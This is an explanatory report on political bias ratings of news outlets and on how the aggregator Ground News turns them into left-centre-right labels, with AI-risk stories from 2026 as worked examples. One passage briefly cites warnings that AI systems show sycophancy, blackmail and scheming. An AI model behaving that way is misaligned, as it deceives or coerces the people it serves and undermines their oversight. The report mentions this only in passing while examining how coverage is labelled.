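All three raters put WIRED on the left, but AllSides uses its most left-wing category and the other two use their mildest left-wing category. WIRED's Ad Fontes score is less than a point outside the middle category, which ends at −6.

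AllSides' rating of *WIRED* shows how quickly a label can change. AllSides had rated the magazine Center since 2020, and respondents in the December 2024 survey agreed, giving it an average of −0.31. In January 2025 a three-person panel rated it −3.00, and AllSides changed its rating to −2.75. If that number is a weighted average of the two results, the panel had about 90 percent of the weight. In February a six-person panel rated the magazine −4.07, and AllSides adopted that figure exactly, so the survey no longer affected the rating.

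The panels looked at WIRED's political coverage. The January reviewers read articles about Meta and X, mostly on the companies' speech policies and their owners' politics. The February review took place while Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was cutting federal spending. Every article AllSides names from the February review concerns Musk or the Trump administration, and reviewers complained, for example, that WIRED kept calling the department "so-called". None of the articles named from either review is mainly about AI. If the survey respondents read a more ordinary mix of the magazine, they and the panels could both have been right. Some panellists thought the longer stories were better and more rounded than the short political ones.

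Ad Fontes' score for WIRED does include technology coverage. Ad Fontes Media's *WIRED Bias and Reliability* lists 25 sample articles, and 12 of them have a bias score of zero, including one about turmoil in Meta's AI unit and one about a Google DeepMind robot. Ad Fontes counts apolitical articles as middle, so these move the magazine's score towards the centre. The lowest score, −11.67, went to an article about Trump supporters celebrating his election victory with violent memes. The 25 scores average −2.65, well inside the middle category, while WIRED's overall score is −6.86. Ad Fontes' secret weighting probably explains part of the difference, and articles no longer on the list may explain the rest.

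MBFC considered technology where it touched politics. As evidence of a left-leaning view, Media Bias/Fact Check's *Wired Magazine* cites a headline about Facebook winning Trump the presidency and an article on what Brett Kavanaugh's appointment to the Supreme Court could mean for the technology industry. Both were published before 2021. The report is dated August 2025 but names Nicholas Thompson as editor in chief, although Katie Drummond was running the magazine by November 2024. Its paragraph on sourcing matches Media Bias/Fact Check's *Daily Source Bias Check* (2021) word for word. MBFC publishes the total score of −3.0 without the four category scores, so readers can't work out how much the technology articles affected it.

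A WIRED article about human extinction from AI would therefore carry AllSides' Left label largely because of how the magazine covered government cuts in early 2025.

### How far the raters agree

People who defend the ratings can point to a study of six sets of them by Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. But these are mostly ratings of quality, such as accuracy and transparency. Where Lin and colleagues did use bias scores, from MBFC and Ad Fontes, they converted them into distance from the centre, which gives a far-left site and an equally far-right site the same value. Two raters could agree perfectly on that measure while disagreeing about which side every outlet is on. (One of the six sets is also a list of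 sites that MBFC had given low credibility, so it could hardly be independent of MBFC.)

*News source bias and sentiment on social media* (Knutson, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on political position. It compared Ad Fontes' and AllSides' 2021 bias scores for 126 American outlets and found a correlation of 0.89. This is strong agreement between companies with quite different methods, but it partly reflects the range of outlets. The wider dataset ran from the left-wing site Wonkette to Breitbart, and raters who can tell such different outlets apart will agree fairly well overall. The correlation reveals less about outlets near the centre. It also reveals little about technology publications, because the study dropped sources that don't explicitly address politics.

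Correlations also don't show whether one rater gives more extreme scores than another. If one rater doubled every score another gave, the correlation would still be 1. *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024) scored 15 articles from each of eight outlets by hand. Its average scores for the outlets correlated at 0.92 with MBFC's, for the seven outlets that had an MBFC score, and at 0.95 with Ad Fontes'. Yet it reports that Fox News had 8.0 out of 10 from MBFC and 11.24 out of 42 from Ad Fontes, which are 80 percent and 27 percent of the way to the right end of their scales. Under MBFC's cut-offs, 8.0 is "Extreme Right".

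The raters may also agree partly because they know the same reputations. AllSides sometimes takes other organisations' research into account, and MBFC's *Ad Fontes Media* (2018, updated July 2026) rates Ad Fontes itself "Least Biased". Outlets can also be scored without anyone judging their content. *Automatic large-scale political bias detection of news outlets* (Rönnback, Emmery and Brighton, 2025) describes scores for nearly 20,000 websites that earlier researchers calculated from the links that registered Democrats and Republicans shared on Twitter. But these scores measure the politics of the people who share an outlet's links, and a magazine can have a left-wing readership without slanting its articles.

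### Whether the ratings are worth having

The demand for ratings comes from distrust. *Bias Busters* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review report on AllSides, cites Pew Research Center polls in which the share of Americans with at least some trust in national news organisations fell from 76 percent in 2016 to 56 percent in 2025. In 2024, 77 percent thought that news organisations tend to favour one side. With ratings, a distrustful reader can learn an unfamiliar website's rough political leaning in a few seconds. The raters are also more open about their work than most newspapers are about their own leanings. AllSides publishes reviewers' comments and Ad Fontes publishes scores for individual articles, so readers can check some of the work themselves.

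The ratings are good enough to tell Breitbart from Wonkette, but there is a risk that people will expect more of them. Kelly McBride, an ethics specialist at Poynter, warned of "a false level of faith" and said she could think of a massive failure at almost every organisation on the charts. AllSides itself tells readers that a Center rating does not mean an outlet is better.

The raters do not agree on a zero point. AllSides aims to reflect the average judgement of Americans, Ad Fontes defines its categories by the positions of current US elected officials, and MBFC sets the zero on its economic scale at support for a mixed economy. If the public moves right, an outlet's AllSides rating can move left even though its coverage hasn't changed. A change in party leaders can likewise shift its Ad Fontes rating. Otero and colleagues accept this and describe their scores as relative to the country's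 politics at the time. But a reader comparing a 2021 rating with a 2026 one may mistake a shift in the scale for a change in the outlet.

AI is especially hard to place on such scales. Ad Fontes asks its analysts for their views on 23 issues, including gun rights, taxation and Social Security, to classify the analysts as left, centre or right. Technology is not one of the 23. The 2021 list included "Regulation of corporations", the issue closest to the dispute over AI, but the current list does not. A column in favour of banning superintelligence is difficult for an analyst to rate because the idea has support from Bernie Sanders on the left and partial agreement from Steve Bannon on the right. Now that Trump has called the danger a hoax, the same column could score further left than it would have in August 2026.

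Reviewers mostly classify their own politics, so what the raters count as the centre is also uncertain. On the WIRED panel, a Center reviewer accused the magazine of siding with "the deep state", a phrase more common among Trump's supporters than among centrists. Henry Brechter, AllSides' editor in chief, told CJR that the current system is "too confined to the left/right binary". His team is developing an AI tool, AllStances, that would set out perhaps ten positions on an issue. Joan Donovan, who teaches journalism at Boston University, compared some of the rating companies to a referee "in a game that has very few rules".

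Conservatives have complained that Ad Fontes favours the left, for instance in The Daily Wire's *Media Ratings Firm Trying To Influence What News Sites You Visit*. Ad Fontes has also been accused of giving low ratings to 29 percent of right-leaning outlets, against 2.9 percent of left-leaning ones. In *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased*, the company disputes this count, which assigned outlets in the middle category to one side or the other. Unequal results would not prove bias, because the outlets may differ in quality. Otero argues that complaints from both sides show the chart is working, but a chart that placed outlets at random would also annoy both sides.

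AllSides has investors, including its co-founder John Gable, but CJR reports that it now earns most of its revenue from services to clients such as Newsweek, the Associated Press and Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider. It also offers to audit newsrooms for bias, and those that pass receive a trademarked "AllSides Balance Certification". Selling services to outlets it rates gives AllSides an obvious conflict of interest. CJR doesn't report that any client bought a better rating, and AllSides kept the Associated Press at Left despite a respectable argument for Lean Left, although the agency may not have been a client yet.

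Ad Fontes has audited news organisations at their request too, but it also sells its scores to advertisers. Otero argues that the danger to a brand comes from partisanship rather than grim news. If advertisers believe her, a bad score can reduce an outlet's income. MBFC is less exposed because its income comes from memberships, donations, advertising and the sale of data, and it reports no corporate or political donors. But one editor there can overrule everyone else.

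## How aggregators turn outlet ratings into a label on an AI story

Ground News labeled the story of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic "37% Right" when it had 207 articles on the site. The same page, *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears* (2026), also reported that 37 percent of the sources leaned left, so the two categories tied for the largest share, at least after rounding. To produce the label, Ground News looked up each outlet's existing rating, counted the outlets in each category and displayed the largest share, so nobody had to read the articles.

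### From separate articles to a coloured bar

Ground News first groups articles about the same story. CJR reports that the site collects articles from more than 40,000 outlets and publishes about 30,000 AI-written summaries of news events a day. *Why I'm skeptical of Ground News* (2024), a blog post, found no explanation of how the grouping works and inferred from the volume that it must be automatic. This is almost certainly right, since the company then listed 18 staff, who would each have had to handle more than 1,600 events a day by hand.

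Next, each outlet gets a rating, which is the average of whatever ratings it has from AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and MBFC. The result falls into one of seven categories from Far Left to Far Right. WIRED, for example, is Left according to AllSides and in the mildest left-wing category according to the other two. Suppose that Left counts as −2 and Lean Left as −1 (Ground News may convert the ratings differently). The average is then

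(−2 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −1.33

and the nearest category is Lean Left. If only AllSides had rated the magazine, it would be Left. An outlet's label can therefore depend on which organisations happened to review it. Averaging also assumes that the raters are measuring from the same centre, which they aren't.

Ground News then drops unrated outlets and sorts the rest into left, centre and right. A Far Left outlet and a Lean Left one count equally at this stage. The three shares make up the bias distribution, and the largest share becomes the short label.

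Ground News tells readers that its rating does not measure specific articles, but readers can easily forget this when the label appears on a page about a single event. Kevin Tang, a startup founder who regularly uses the site, told CJR that it "makes it pretty clear what the partisan lines on a particular issue" will be. The bar cannot show those lines, because an outlet that mocked Coxon's warning would count the same as one that believed it.

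### What the percentages leave out

Two clusters from September 2026 show how many articles the bar can leave out. One covers Volker Türk's warning of existential risk, and the other covers President Trump's dismissal of such fears. Both counts were taken at a single point in time, and clusters can grow.

| | Türk's warning | Trump's dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 178 | 45 |
| Rated left | 25 (37%) | 10 (50%) |
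| Rated centre | 23 (34%) | 6 (30%) |
| Rated right | 20 (29%) | 4 (20%) |
| Not rated | 110 | 25 |

The percentages in the table are shares of the rated articles only. In the Türk cluster, 110 of the 178 articles, or 62 percent, came from unrated outlets and were left out. The 25 articles from left-rated outlets were 37 percent of the rated articles but only 14 percent of the whole cluster. The true left share would be 14 percent if all the unrated outlets leaned right and 76 percent if they all leaned left. Neither extreme is likely, but the unrated outlets are probably not a random sample either, because American raters have most reason to review large American outlets, and a UN official's speech in Geneva attracts coverage from around the world.

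The left's lead in that cluster is also very small. If one left-rated outlet were re-rated as centre, left and centre would be tied at 24. If two were, centre would have the largest share, and the label on Türk's speech would change even though the coverage had not.

Coverage of Trump's dismissal looks more lopsided, at 50 percent left and 20 percent right, but with only 20 rated articles, each one counts for five percentage points. If two outlets moved from left to centre, the two groups would tie at eight each. They would also tie if four of the 25 unrated outlets were rated centre, and a fifth would put centre ahead. Chance can also produce a split like this. If each of 20 outlets were equally likely to be left, centre or right, one group would have at least half of them more than a quarter of the time.

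The bar also doesn't show how much AI coverage normally comes from left-rated outlets, so a reader who sees "50% Left" can't tell whether the left was especially interested in the story. Websites rated left or left-centre published about 66 percent of the American articles on AI harms that Allaham and colleagues collected. A 50 percent share would be low by comparison, though the comparison is rough because their sample ended in 2024 and used only MBFC's ratings. A more informative bar would show how far a story's coverage differs from the usual mix for its subject.

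The Coxon story shows how a label can change as articles arrive. Earlier, left and right were tied at 37 percent each and centre had about 26 percent. Ground News' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Says AI Labs 'Gambling With Our Lives'*, which seems to be a later version of the same cluster, had grown to 448 articles, and centre had the largest share, at 37 percent. Coxon's posts were the same throughout, and a few dozen local or foreign websites covering the story later could have caused the change.

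### When a story becomes a Blindspot

Ground News highlights some lopsided stories as Blindspots. By its published rule, a story is a Blindspot for the left if fewer than 10 left-leaning sources cover it, the right-leaning share *R* is at least 33 percent, and the left-leaning share *L* is small enough to satisfy

*L* ≤ (*R* − 33) × 30/37

When *R*, the percentage of sources that lean right, is 33, the left share must be zero. The limit on the left share rises in a straight line to 30 percent when *R* is 70. When *R* is 50, for example, the limit is 17 × 30/37, or about 13.8 percent. Above 70, the limit has no effect because the left and right shares cannot add up to more than 100 percent.

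The limit of 10 sources matters most for big stories. If 100 right-leaning, 12 left-leaning and 10 centre outlets cover a story, the right has 82 percent of the coverage and the left about 10 percent, but 12 left-leaning sources are too many for the story to be a left Blindspot. A story with seven right-leaning sources and three left-leaning ones does qualify, although 30 percent of its sources lean left. The limit makes some sense, because a reader on the left could hardly miss a story that a dozen left-leaning outlets had covered. But it means a Blindspot label doesn't measure how lopsided the coverage is.

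The Coxon cluster was far from being a left Blindspot. Because 37 percent of its sources were on the right, the left share would have had to be about 3 percent or less. Trump's dismissal was much closer to being a Blindspot for the right, if Ground News applies the same numbers in reverse. With 50 percent of the sources on the left, the limit for the right was 13.8 percent, and its share was 20 percent. If the outlet behind one of the four right-rated articles had lost its rating, the shares would have been 52.6 percent left and 15.8 percent right. The limit would then have been 15.9 percent, so the story could have been labeled a Blindspot for the right.

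Blindspots could still be useful for AI news. If conservative outlets stopped covering warnings about extinction after Trump called the danger a hoax, a series of Blindspots for the right would be one of the first visible signs. Readers of those outlets would also learn what they were missing.

But one side may leave out a story because its editors checked it and found no support for it. *Why I'm skeptical of Ground News* describes a left Blindspot from November 2023 with the headline "As Many As 200 FBI Agents Involved on January 6". All 11 sources leaned right, which easily met the rule, but they were all repeating one Newsmax interview in which a congressman said he suspected this. The rule would have counted a left-leaning newspaper that investigated the claim and dropped it the same as one that never heard of it.

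The post also examined 500 Blindspots from November and December 2023. Stories covered mostly by the right had an average of 2.7 high-factuality sources and 3 low-factuality ones, while stories covered mostly by the left had 10.9 and 0.2. The writer plainly dislikes right-wing media and picked the false stories by hand, and the factuality scores come from two of the organisations that supply the political ratings. But the gap is large, and small clusters on the right can't explain it, because the overall number of sources per story was similar on both sides (16.4 and 17.7). The figures are three years old and cover all subjects, so they don't show that Blindspots about AI have the same problem.

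### One interview in several clusters

Everything so far assumes that the software has grouped the articles correctly. In February 2026, Dario Amodei said on the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times* that Anthropic was not sure whether its model Claude was conscious. Ground News split the coverage into several clusters with very different labels.

One cluster was labeled 60 percent right. Another, Ground News' *Anthropic CEO Says Company No Longer Sure Whether Claude Is Conscious* (2026), was labeled 100 percent left and took its summary from the website Futurism, possibly its only source. Ground News' *Is AI Becoming Conscious?* was labeled 100 percent right. In March, Ground News' *Anthropic CEO says AI models being 'conscious' is not a possibility we* (2026) was labeled 100 percent left and took its summary from Market Realist, a financial site. A reader could have concluded that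 doubts about Claude's consciousness were a right-wing or a left-wing concern, depending on which page they saw first.

Small clusters produce most of these extremes. A single article from a rated outlet always gives a bar that is 100 percent one colour. If the 60 percent in the first cluster stood for three outlets out of five, adding one left-leaning article from another cluster would have made it a tie.

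The all-right cluster contained two articles, and the second looks like a machine translation of the first. Its headline is almost identical, but "Claude's behavior" has become "Crowder's behavior", and the text below calls the model "Cloud". The bar therefore seems to summarise one article and a garbled copy of it. The page also meets all three published conditions for a left Blindspot, with no left-leaning sources and 100 percent of its coverage on the right. Ground News may also require a minimum number of sources. If it doesn't, its rule would mark this as a story the left had missed, even though the interview was given to the New York Times.

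### Copies and foreign outlets

Ground News gives each repost of a report the label of the outlet that ran it. For example, Fortune also ran the Associated Press report on Coxon. CJR describes a Ground News page from September 2025 that counted the AP as left-leaning, while MBFC places Fortune right of centre. The same text can therefore add to the left share when the AP publishes it and to the centre or right share when Fortune does.

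Rewritten articles have the same effect. One article in the Coxon cluster retells an Axios report and credits Axios in its second sentence. The original, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), compiled public posts on X. If both articles were in the cluster, Ground News counted two outlets for one short piece of reporting. Removing copies would make the bar a better measure of independent journalism but a worse measure of what each side's readers saw, which is presumably what Ground News wants to show. The site could report counts both with and without copies.

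A left-right label is even less informative when the outlet is foreign, because AllSides and Ad Fontes define their categories by American politics. The first two articles listed in the 207-article Coxon cluster came from Rome and Istanbul, and both had the label Lean Left. An Italian newspaper may support public health care without taking a side in any dispute an American reader would recognise, and its view of Coxon is even harder to guess from the label.

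The worst case is the Russian news site vz.ru, which Ground News labels Lean Right, so it adds to the right share of a story just as an American conservative newspaper would. Media Bias/Fact Check's *VZ.ru (Vzglyad)* gives it a similar political rating, Right-Center, but also calls it "questionable" and lists state propaganda, poor sources, censorship and failed fact checks. The site's owner is an institute associated with the Russian presidential administration. Free users of Ground News see the Lean Right label but not Media Bias/Fact Check's warning.

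AllSides had the same difficulty with another Russian outlet, the state broadcaster RT. AllSides' *RT* gives it a score of 2.00, or Lean Right, with low confidence. Some of the reviewers doubted that the scale suited an outlet that publishes what is useful to the Russian government and so might move left or right as circumstances change. Its report on American AI companies, for example, could reflect Russia's interest in American technology policy, which a left-right bar can't show. AllSides can explain this doubt on its page about RT, but the explanation is lost when an aggregator counts the rating toward a percentage.

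### The machine-written summary

Above the list of articles, Ground News displays a few bullet points labelled "Insights by Ground AI". Ground News says on its help page that this summary covers "the key points from all of the articles" on a story. Ground News' *How We're Using AI to Help You See the Full Story* (2023) introduced an earlier feature, Frames, which used ChatGPT to summarise the coverage from each side. Frames typically drew on only two prominent articles each from left, centre and right. For a cluster the size of Coxon's, that would be six articles out of 448, or 1.3 percent. The summaries deliberately kept each side's slant so that readers could compare them, and the company warned that they might contain errors.

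At one point, a subheading on the Coxon pages attributed the estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction to researchers in general. Fortune (2026) reported that it was Evan Hubinger's personal estimate. By the time the cluster had 448 articles, the subheading named Hubinger but still left out the ten-year period, which appeared only in a bullet point below.

The summary on the 207-article page attributes to Coxon a warning that "AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control" and a list of behaviours such as sycophancy, blackmail and scheming. These phrases closely match a passage in Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Coxon may have been quoting his chief executive, but it seems more likely that an article discussed both men and the software attributed Amodei's words to Coxon. Journalists made similar mistakes that week, but a mistake in the summary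 appears above the whole cluster, where people will read it before any of the articles and perhaps instead of them.

The later summary also reports that more than 1,300 employees signed a letter "calling for a coordinated slowdown". The July letter asked for support for pacing tools, which a person could want without favouring a slowdown now.

Another line on the 207-article page reads "BizToc broke the news" on 9 September, although the summary above it cites the Wall Street Journal. BizToc collects business news from other sites, and the Journal had published its exclusive shortly before Coxon's first post. Ground News also credits Futurism with breaking the news of Amodei's remarks about Claude, although Futurism's own article attributes them to the New York Times podcast. "Broke the news" probably means that an outlet's article had the earliest time stamp in the cluster. If so, an outlet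 can get the credit by copying a story quickly, and readers who use the line to find the original reporting will go to the wrong outlet.

### How AllSides chooses its articles

AllSides is also an aggregator, but people choose the articles for its main product, the Headline Roundup. An editorial team with members from the left, centre and right usually picks three articles on a subject, one from each side, and writes a summary of how they differ. According to AllSides (2026), the editors try to compare news with news and opinion with opinion, and to avoid letting one unusual article represent a whole side. They also rotate the order of the three headlines so that the left isn't always first, where more people would read it.

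AllSides' *News Curation Principles* says that a system from Perigon selects hundreds of articles a day, and that an editor must review each one before it reaches the main feed. AI sometimes writes the first draft of a roundup, and AllSides then adds a line saying that its staff "(of humans)" revised it. AllSides' chief operating officer, Alice Griesemer Sheehan, told CJR that human staff write the site's content, a description that omits the AI first drafts.

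An editor who reads three articles can notice that two are the same AP report, or that a translation has renamed the AI model. But because editors choose the articles, the mix doesn't reflect how many outlets on each side covered the story. In the first half of 2025, AllSides took 36 percent of its articles from outlets on the left, 30 percent from the centre and 34 percent from the right. These shares result from a policy of balance, so they don't measure which side covered AI more. If 90 left-leaning outlets and 10 right-leaning ones reported a warning about extinction, a normal roundup would still have one article from each side. When one side has ignored a story, AllSides sometimes publishes a "lopsided" roundup and describes the gap in words. This serves the same purpose as a Blindspot but relies on an editor's judgement instead of a formula, so it is more flexible, but outsiders can't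 check it by repeating a calculation.

Even when people select the stories, the label still comes from the outlet's rating. On 14 September AllSides listed a Washington Post article about AI company leaders who wanted a pact to slow their competition, and about Trump's wish to go faster. AllSides' *Trump wants to push tempo of AI race* (2026) labels the article "From the Left" and shows the newspaper's Lean Left rating. The excerpt on the page sets out both positions and supports neither. "From the Left" is true of the publication, by AllSides' own rating, but a reader could easily take it to mean that slowing down AI was the left's idea, or that the article argued for it.

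AllSides headlined its roundup on Coxon with his resignation from Anthropic and his statement that AI "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. The headline keeps the speaker, the uncertainty and the deadline, and is better than many of the articles' own headlines. AllSides chooses the articles by hand, but its headline still presents the claim as Coxon's own, when he had said that the people building AI believe it.

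### CJR's objections and the company's replies

CJR's September 2025 article criticizes Ground News as a substitute for journalism. It describes a front page where the top headline had a bias bar and AI-written bullet points but no news source. Readers had to click on the story and scroll down to find out who had reported it. CJR argues that improving the news would require hiring and training more journalists, and that rating work others have already published is "just cheaper".

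But Harleen Kaur, the chief executive and a former aerospace engineer, wrote to CJR that a news event "shatters into competing narratives" as it passes through the media, and that people lack a simple way to assess the facts. Comparing coverage does help readers see how accounts differ. A reader who opened three reports on Hubinger's estimate would notice that one gave a ten-year period and another didn't. Comparison is less helpful for assessing the facts, because all three reports could repeat the same mistake. Both CJR's objection and Kaur's defence also depend on whether people open the articles, since someone who reads only the bar and the bullet points misses both the comparison and the journalism.

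Sheehan told CJR that Ground News uses AllSides' ratings without formal permission or payment. Dave Van Zandt, the founder of MBFC, said his organisation had no agreement with the company, while Vanessa Otero said Ground News pays for Ad Fontes' ratings. Ground News replied that it does not disclose business arrangements. Its averages depend on these arrangements. If AllSides withdrew its ratings, WIRED's average in the example above would move from −1.33 to −1, and outlets that only AllSides had rated would drop out of the bars.

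CJR also questioned Ground News's advertising, which relies on YouTube creators across the political spectrum. They include Adam Conover on the left, who promised viewers "the real truth", and PaxTube, a far-right commentator known for anti-LGBTQ and antisemitic posts. The company replied that sponsoring creators is "never an endorsement of their personal views" and that it wants to reach people in closed communities. This is a fair answer about PaxTube, since a service meant for people who see only one side has to advertise to them. But it doesn't address Conover's promise, which the service can't keep because counting outlets doesn't establish what is true.

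The company said that it collects no demographic information about its audience, and supplied a survey in which 304 readers were spread evenly across the political spectrum. That is a small sample for an app with millions of downloads, and CJR doesn't report how the company chose the respondents. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who founded FactCheck.org, doubts that readers of any political view want what such services offer. She told CJR that people who ask for unbiased news mean "news I don't recognize as biased".

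## How well an outlet's rating describes its AI coverage

Readers can safely infer from an outlet's "Lean Left" rating that its article about AI leans left only if most of the outlet's articles lean left, its AI coverage leans the same way as its other coverage, and positions on AI divide into left and right. Researchers have tested the first assumption several times, with very different results, and the second less often. The third was doubtful even in autumn 2026, after President Trump had strongly signaled a party position on AI.

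### How much one outlet's articles differ

For *Fair and Balanced?* (2016), Budak, Goel and Rao had 749 online workers judge 10,502 political articles published in 2013 by thirteen major news outlets and two political blogs. The workers rated how positive or negative each article was towards Democrats, and separately towards Republicans. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The outlets' averages were in the expected order, but the gaps were small. The New York Times averaged −0.05 and Fox News 0.11, on a scale where one step, such as from "neutral" to "somewhat positive", was worth 0.5.

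The averages were close to zero partly because most news reports didn't lean either way. About 70 percent of the New York Times' news reports were neutral, 20 percent leaned left and 10 percent leaned right, so assuming that a Times news report leaned left would have been wrong about four times out of five. An outlet's lean was a better guide to its opinion pieces. At Fox News, 63 percent of those leaned right and 6 percent leaned left.

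These figures predate Trump's presidency. The score reflects only how an article treats the two parties, so an article that argues for lower taxes without mentioning either party could still count as neutral.

Later studies seem to contradict one another. *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets* (Ganguly, Kulshrestha et al., 2020) warned that articles may not follow their outlet's leaning. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino et al., 2020) and *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies* (Park, Mergerson et al., 2023) both found that they nearly always do. The largest and newest study, *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer et al., 2026), found that slant varies widely among articles from the same outlet.

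| Study | Articles | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguly and colleagues | 460, on gun policy and immigration | Online workers | More than 50% did not match their outlet's label |
| Baly and colleagues | 34,737, from 73 outlets | AllSides | 3.1% did not match |
| Park and colleagues | 662, on US politics | Trained coders | 4.7% did not match |
| Braghieri and colleagues | About 1 million, from about 100 outlets | A language model trained on experts' ratings | 70% of the variation in slant was within outlets |

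The 3.1 percent is the least informative of these results, because it may come from comparing AllSides' labels with themselves. Baly and colleagues describe the labels they took from AllSides as judgements of individual articles. But Spinde, Kreuter and colleagues (2021), who used articles from the same site in *Do You Think It's Biased?*, say that AllSides rates only the outlet. AllSides' page on Trump and the AI race fits their account, since it labelled a Washington Post article "From the Left" based on the newspaper's rating. If most of the articles were given their outlet's label, a 97 percent match is unsurprising.

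Park and colleagues ran a real test of outlet ratings, but it was an easy one to pass. Their coders read the articles without knowing the source and labeled each one liberal, conservative or neutral. The researchers then dropped the 104 neutral articles out of 907. If they had counted those as mismatches, the match between outlet ratings and article labels would have fallen from 95 percent to roughly 84. Many of their sources were also openly partisan, and an outlet rating describes that kind of website very well. All 79 articles from NewsBusters were labeled conservative, for example, and 71 of the 76 from Salon were labeled liberal.

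Ganguly and colleagues kept the neutral category, which leaves more ways to disagree, and relied on non-experts. Their result and that of Park and colleagues can therefore both be right. When an article takes a side, the outlet's label is a good guide to which one, but it is a poor guide to whether the article takes a side at all.

In Braghieri and colleagues' data, 70 percent of the variation in articles' measured slant is within outlets. Guessing each article's slant from its outlet's average would therefore capture only the remaining 30 percent, a correlation of about 0.55 between the guess and the article's score. Some of the variation within outlets may be the model's error. If errors made up 20 of those 70 points, the outlets would still account for only 37.5 percent of the true variation.

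Readers' impressions are consistent with this. Spinde and colleagues showed each of 663 Americans the plain text of one of 190 articles and asked how liberal or conservative it was. Their answers had a correlation of 0.445 with the AllSides rating. Each article had only three or four readers, so disagreements among them must have lowered the correlation. The researchers also deliberately chose many strongly slanted articles, which probably raised it.

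How well an outlet's rating describes what people read also depends on how they reach its articles. In 2019 data from Braghieri and colleagues, articles with an extreme slant were four times as likely as moderate ones to circulate widely on Facebook. Democrats and Republicans who went directly to outlets' home pages mostly chose different outlets, but within any one outlet they read articles with about the same slant. Among those who arrived through social media, the two groups read articles with different slants even within the same outlet. A Democrat might see the New York Times mainly through a left-wing columnist and a Republican through a right-wing one, though the newspaper's rating would be the same for both.

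Outlet ratings were a much worse guide to accuracy. Park and colleagues checked the claims in each article and compared the results with the outlet's credibility rating from NewsGuard, another rating company. The two agreed 51 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. NewsGuard had rated NewsBusters credible, but 32 of the outlet's 79 articles contained at least one false or misleading major claim. It had given Bipartisan Report a bad rating, but 64 of that outlet's 76 articles were mostly true. Judging an article about AI by its outlet's factuality rating may therefore mislead readers more than relying on the political label.

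### Whether a leaning carries over to AI

An outlet could take consistent positions on abortion and taxes but not on AI. Budak and colleagues compared the New York Times and Fox News on fourteen subjects and found Fox further right on every one, but the gap was often tiny. On civil rights, for example, the Times scored −0.01 and Fox 0.07.

A story's subject also affected its score. In both outlets, stories about Republican scandals scored as the most left-leaning and stories about Democratic scandals as the most right-leaning, because it is hard to report a scandal without reflecting badly on the party involved. The same would happen with some AI stories. A report quoting several scientists who disagreed with Trump's "hoax" posts would score as left-leaning in any newspaper because it would be negative towards a Republican, whatever the reporter thought about the risk of extinction.

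Ganguly and colleagues tested whether an outlet's political leaning stays the same across two subjects, guns and immigration, and concluded that researchers should not assume it does. Both subjects are among the most partisan in American politics. If an outlet's leaning varies even between them, it would be odd to expect it to stay the same on AI, which most political reporters had hardly covered before 2023.

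None of these studies tested AI coverage, and several excluded technology. Budak and colleagues had workers sort articles into newspaper sections, then removed everything under science, technology and health as "non-news". Park and colleagues removed anything that wasn't about US politics. Baly and colleagues mention technology and sport as subjects whose articles lack political bias. These filters would probably have removed an article on whether people could lose control of AI. An outlet's rating can also be based on other subjects. AllSides moved WIRED to Left after its reviewers had read about Elon Musk and the Trump administration.

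An outlet's political bias rating is likely to be most accurate for an opinion column about AI that attacks or defends a politician, and least accurate for a news report on a safety test.

### Positions that left and right can't sort

Disputes about AI policy involve several disagreements at once. The table shows two answers to each of four questions, taken from people whose views were in the news in September 2026.

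| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| How fast should AI develop? | Faster (Donald Trump) | The most advanced work should pause (Bernie Sanders) |
| Which harms deserve the most attention? | Those AI already causes (Natasha Lennard) | The possible death of everyone (Jacob Coxon) |
| Who should decide what is safe? | Companies, under voluntary commitments (the White House accord) | A federal department that must approve each advanced system (Sanders) |
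| Should countries race or cooperate? | The rivalry with China comes first (Trump) | Governments should agree on red lines (Volker Türk) |

Lennard, who writes from the left, is in the same column as Trump, but sharing an answer to one question doesn't mean they agree on the others. Four questions with two answers each allow 16 combinations, which a three-colour bar can't distinguish. Some answers also don't fit neatly into the table. Türk warned about both present harms and existential risk, and Dario Amodei wanted a slower pace without a halt.

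The third question is closest to an ordinary left-right dispute, because Americans have long argued about how far government should regulate business, so an outlet's label may be a fair guide to its answer. The label is a worse guide to the first question, on which Sanders and Steve Bannon both want limits, and to the second, which divides the left. If Republican politicians and conservative outlets all adopted Trump's position, a "right" label would predict all four answers, and the ratings would become more accurate without any change in method.

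In September, Fox Business ran an alarming version of Evan Hubinger's estimate, while a Fox News column accused NBC and ABC of scaremongering over it. MBFC places both Fox brands right of centre, so a bias distribution based on its ratings would count the two articles on the same side, despite their opposite treatments of the estimate.

Outlets with different ratings can also run the same text, as the Associated Press and Fortune did with the report on Coxon. Writers on opposite political sides can reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Lennard and the Fox columnist both objected to the prominence of extinction. Lennard argued that it distracts from present harms, while the columnist called it speculation. An aggregator that sorted articles by how seriously they took the danger would group their articles together.

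### When the outlet's label becomes the finding

Researchers comparing how left- and right-leaning outlets cover AI often give each article its outlet's rating, as Allaham and colleagues did with MBFC ratings. The main reason is the cost of labelling articles individually. *DpgMedia2019* (Yeh, Loni and colleagues, 2019) used the publisher to label more than 100,000 Dutch articles but had readers judge only 776. Having experts label a single sentence can cost four to six euros, according to *NewsUnfold* (Hinterreiter, Wessel and colleagues, 2024).

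Researchers overstate the result when they describe it as a difference between left-wing and right-wing coverage of AI. Views on economics and society make up 70 percent of an outlet's MBFC score, so the study shows only that outlets with certain views on those subjects published more or fewer articles about a given risk. Concluding that the articles themselves lean left or right requires assuming that they share their outlet's leaning, which is what needs to be shown.

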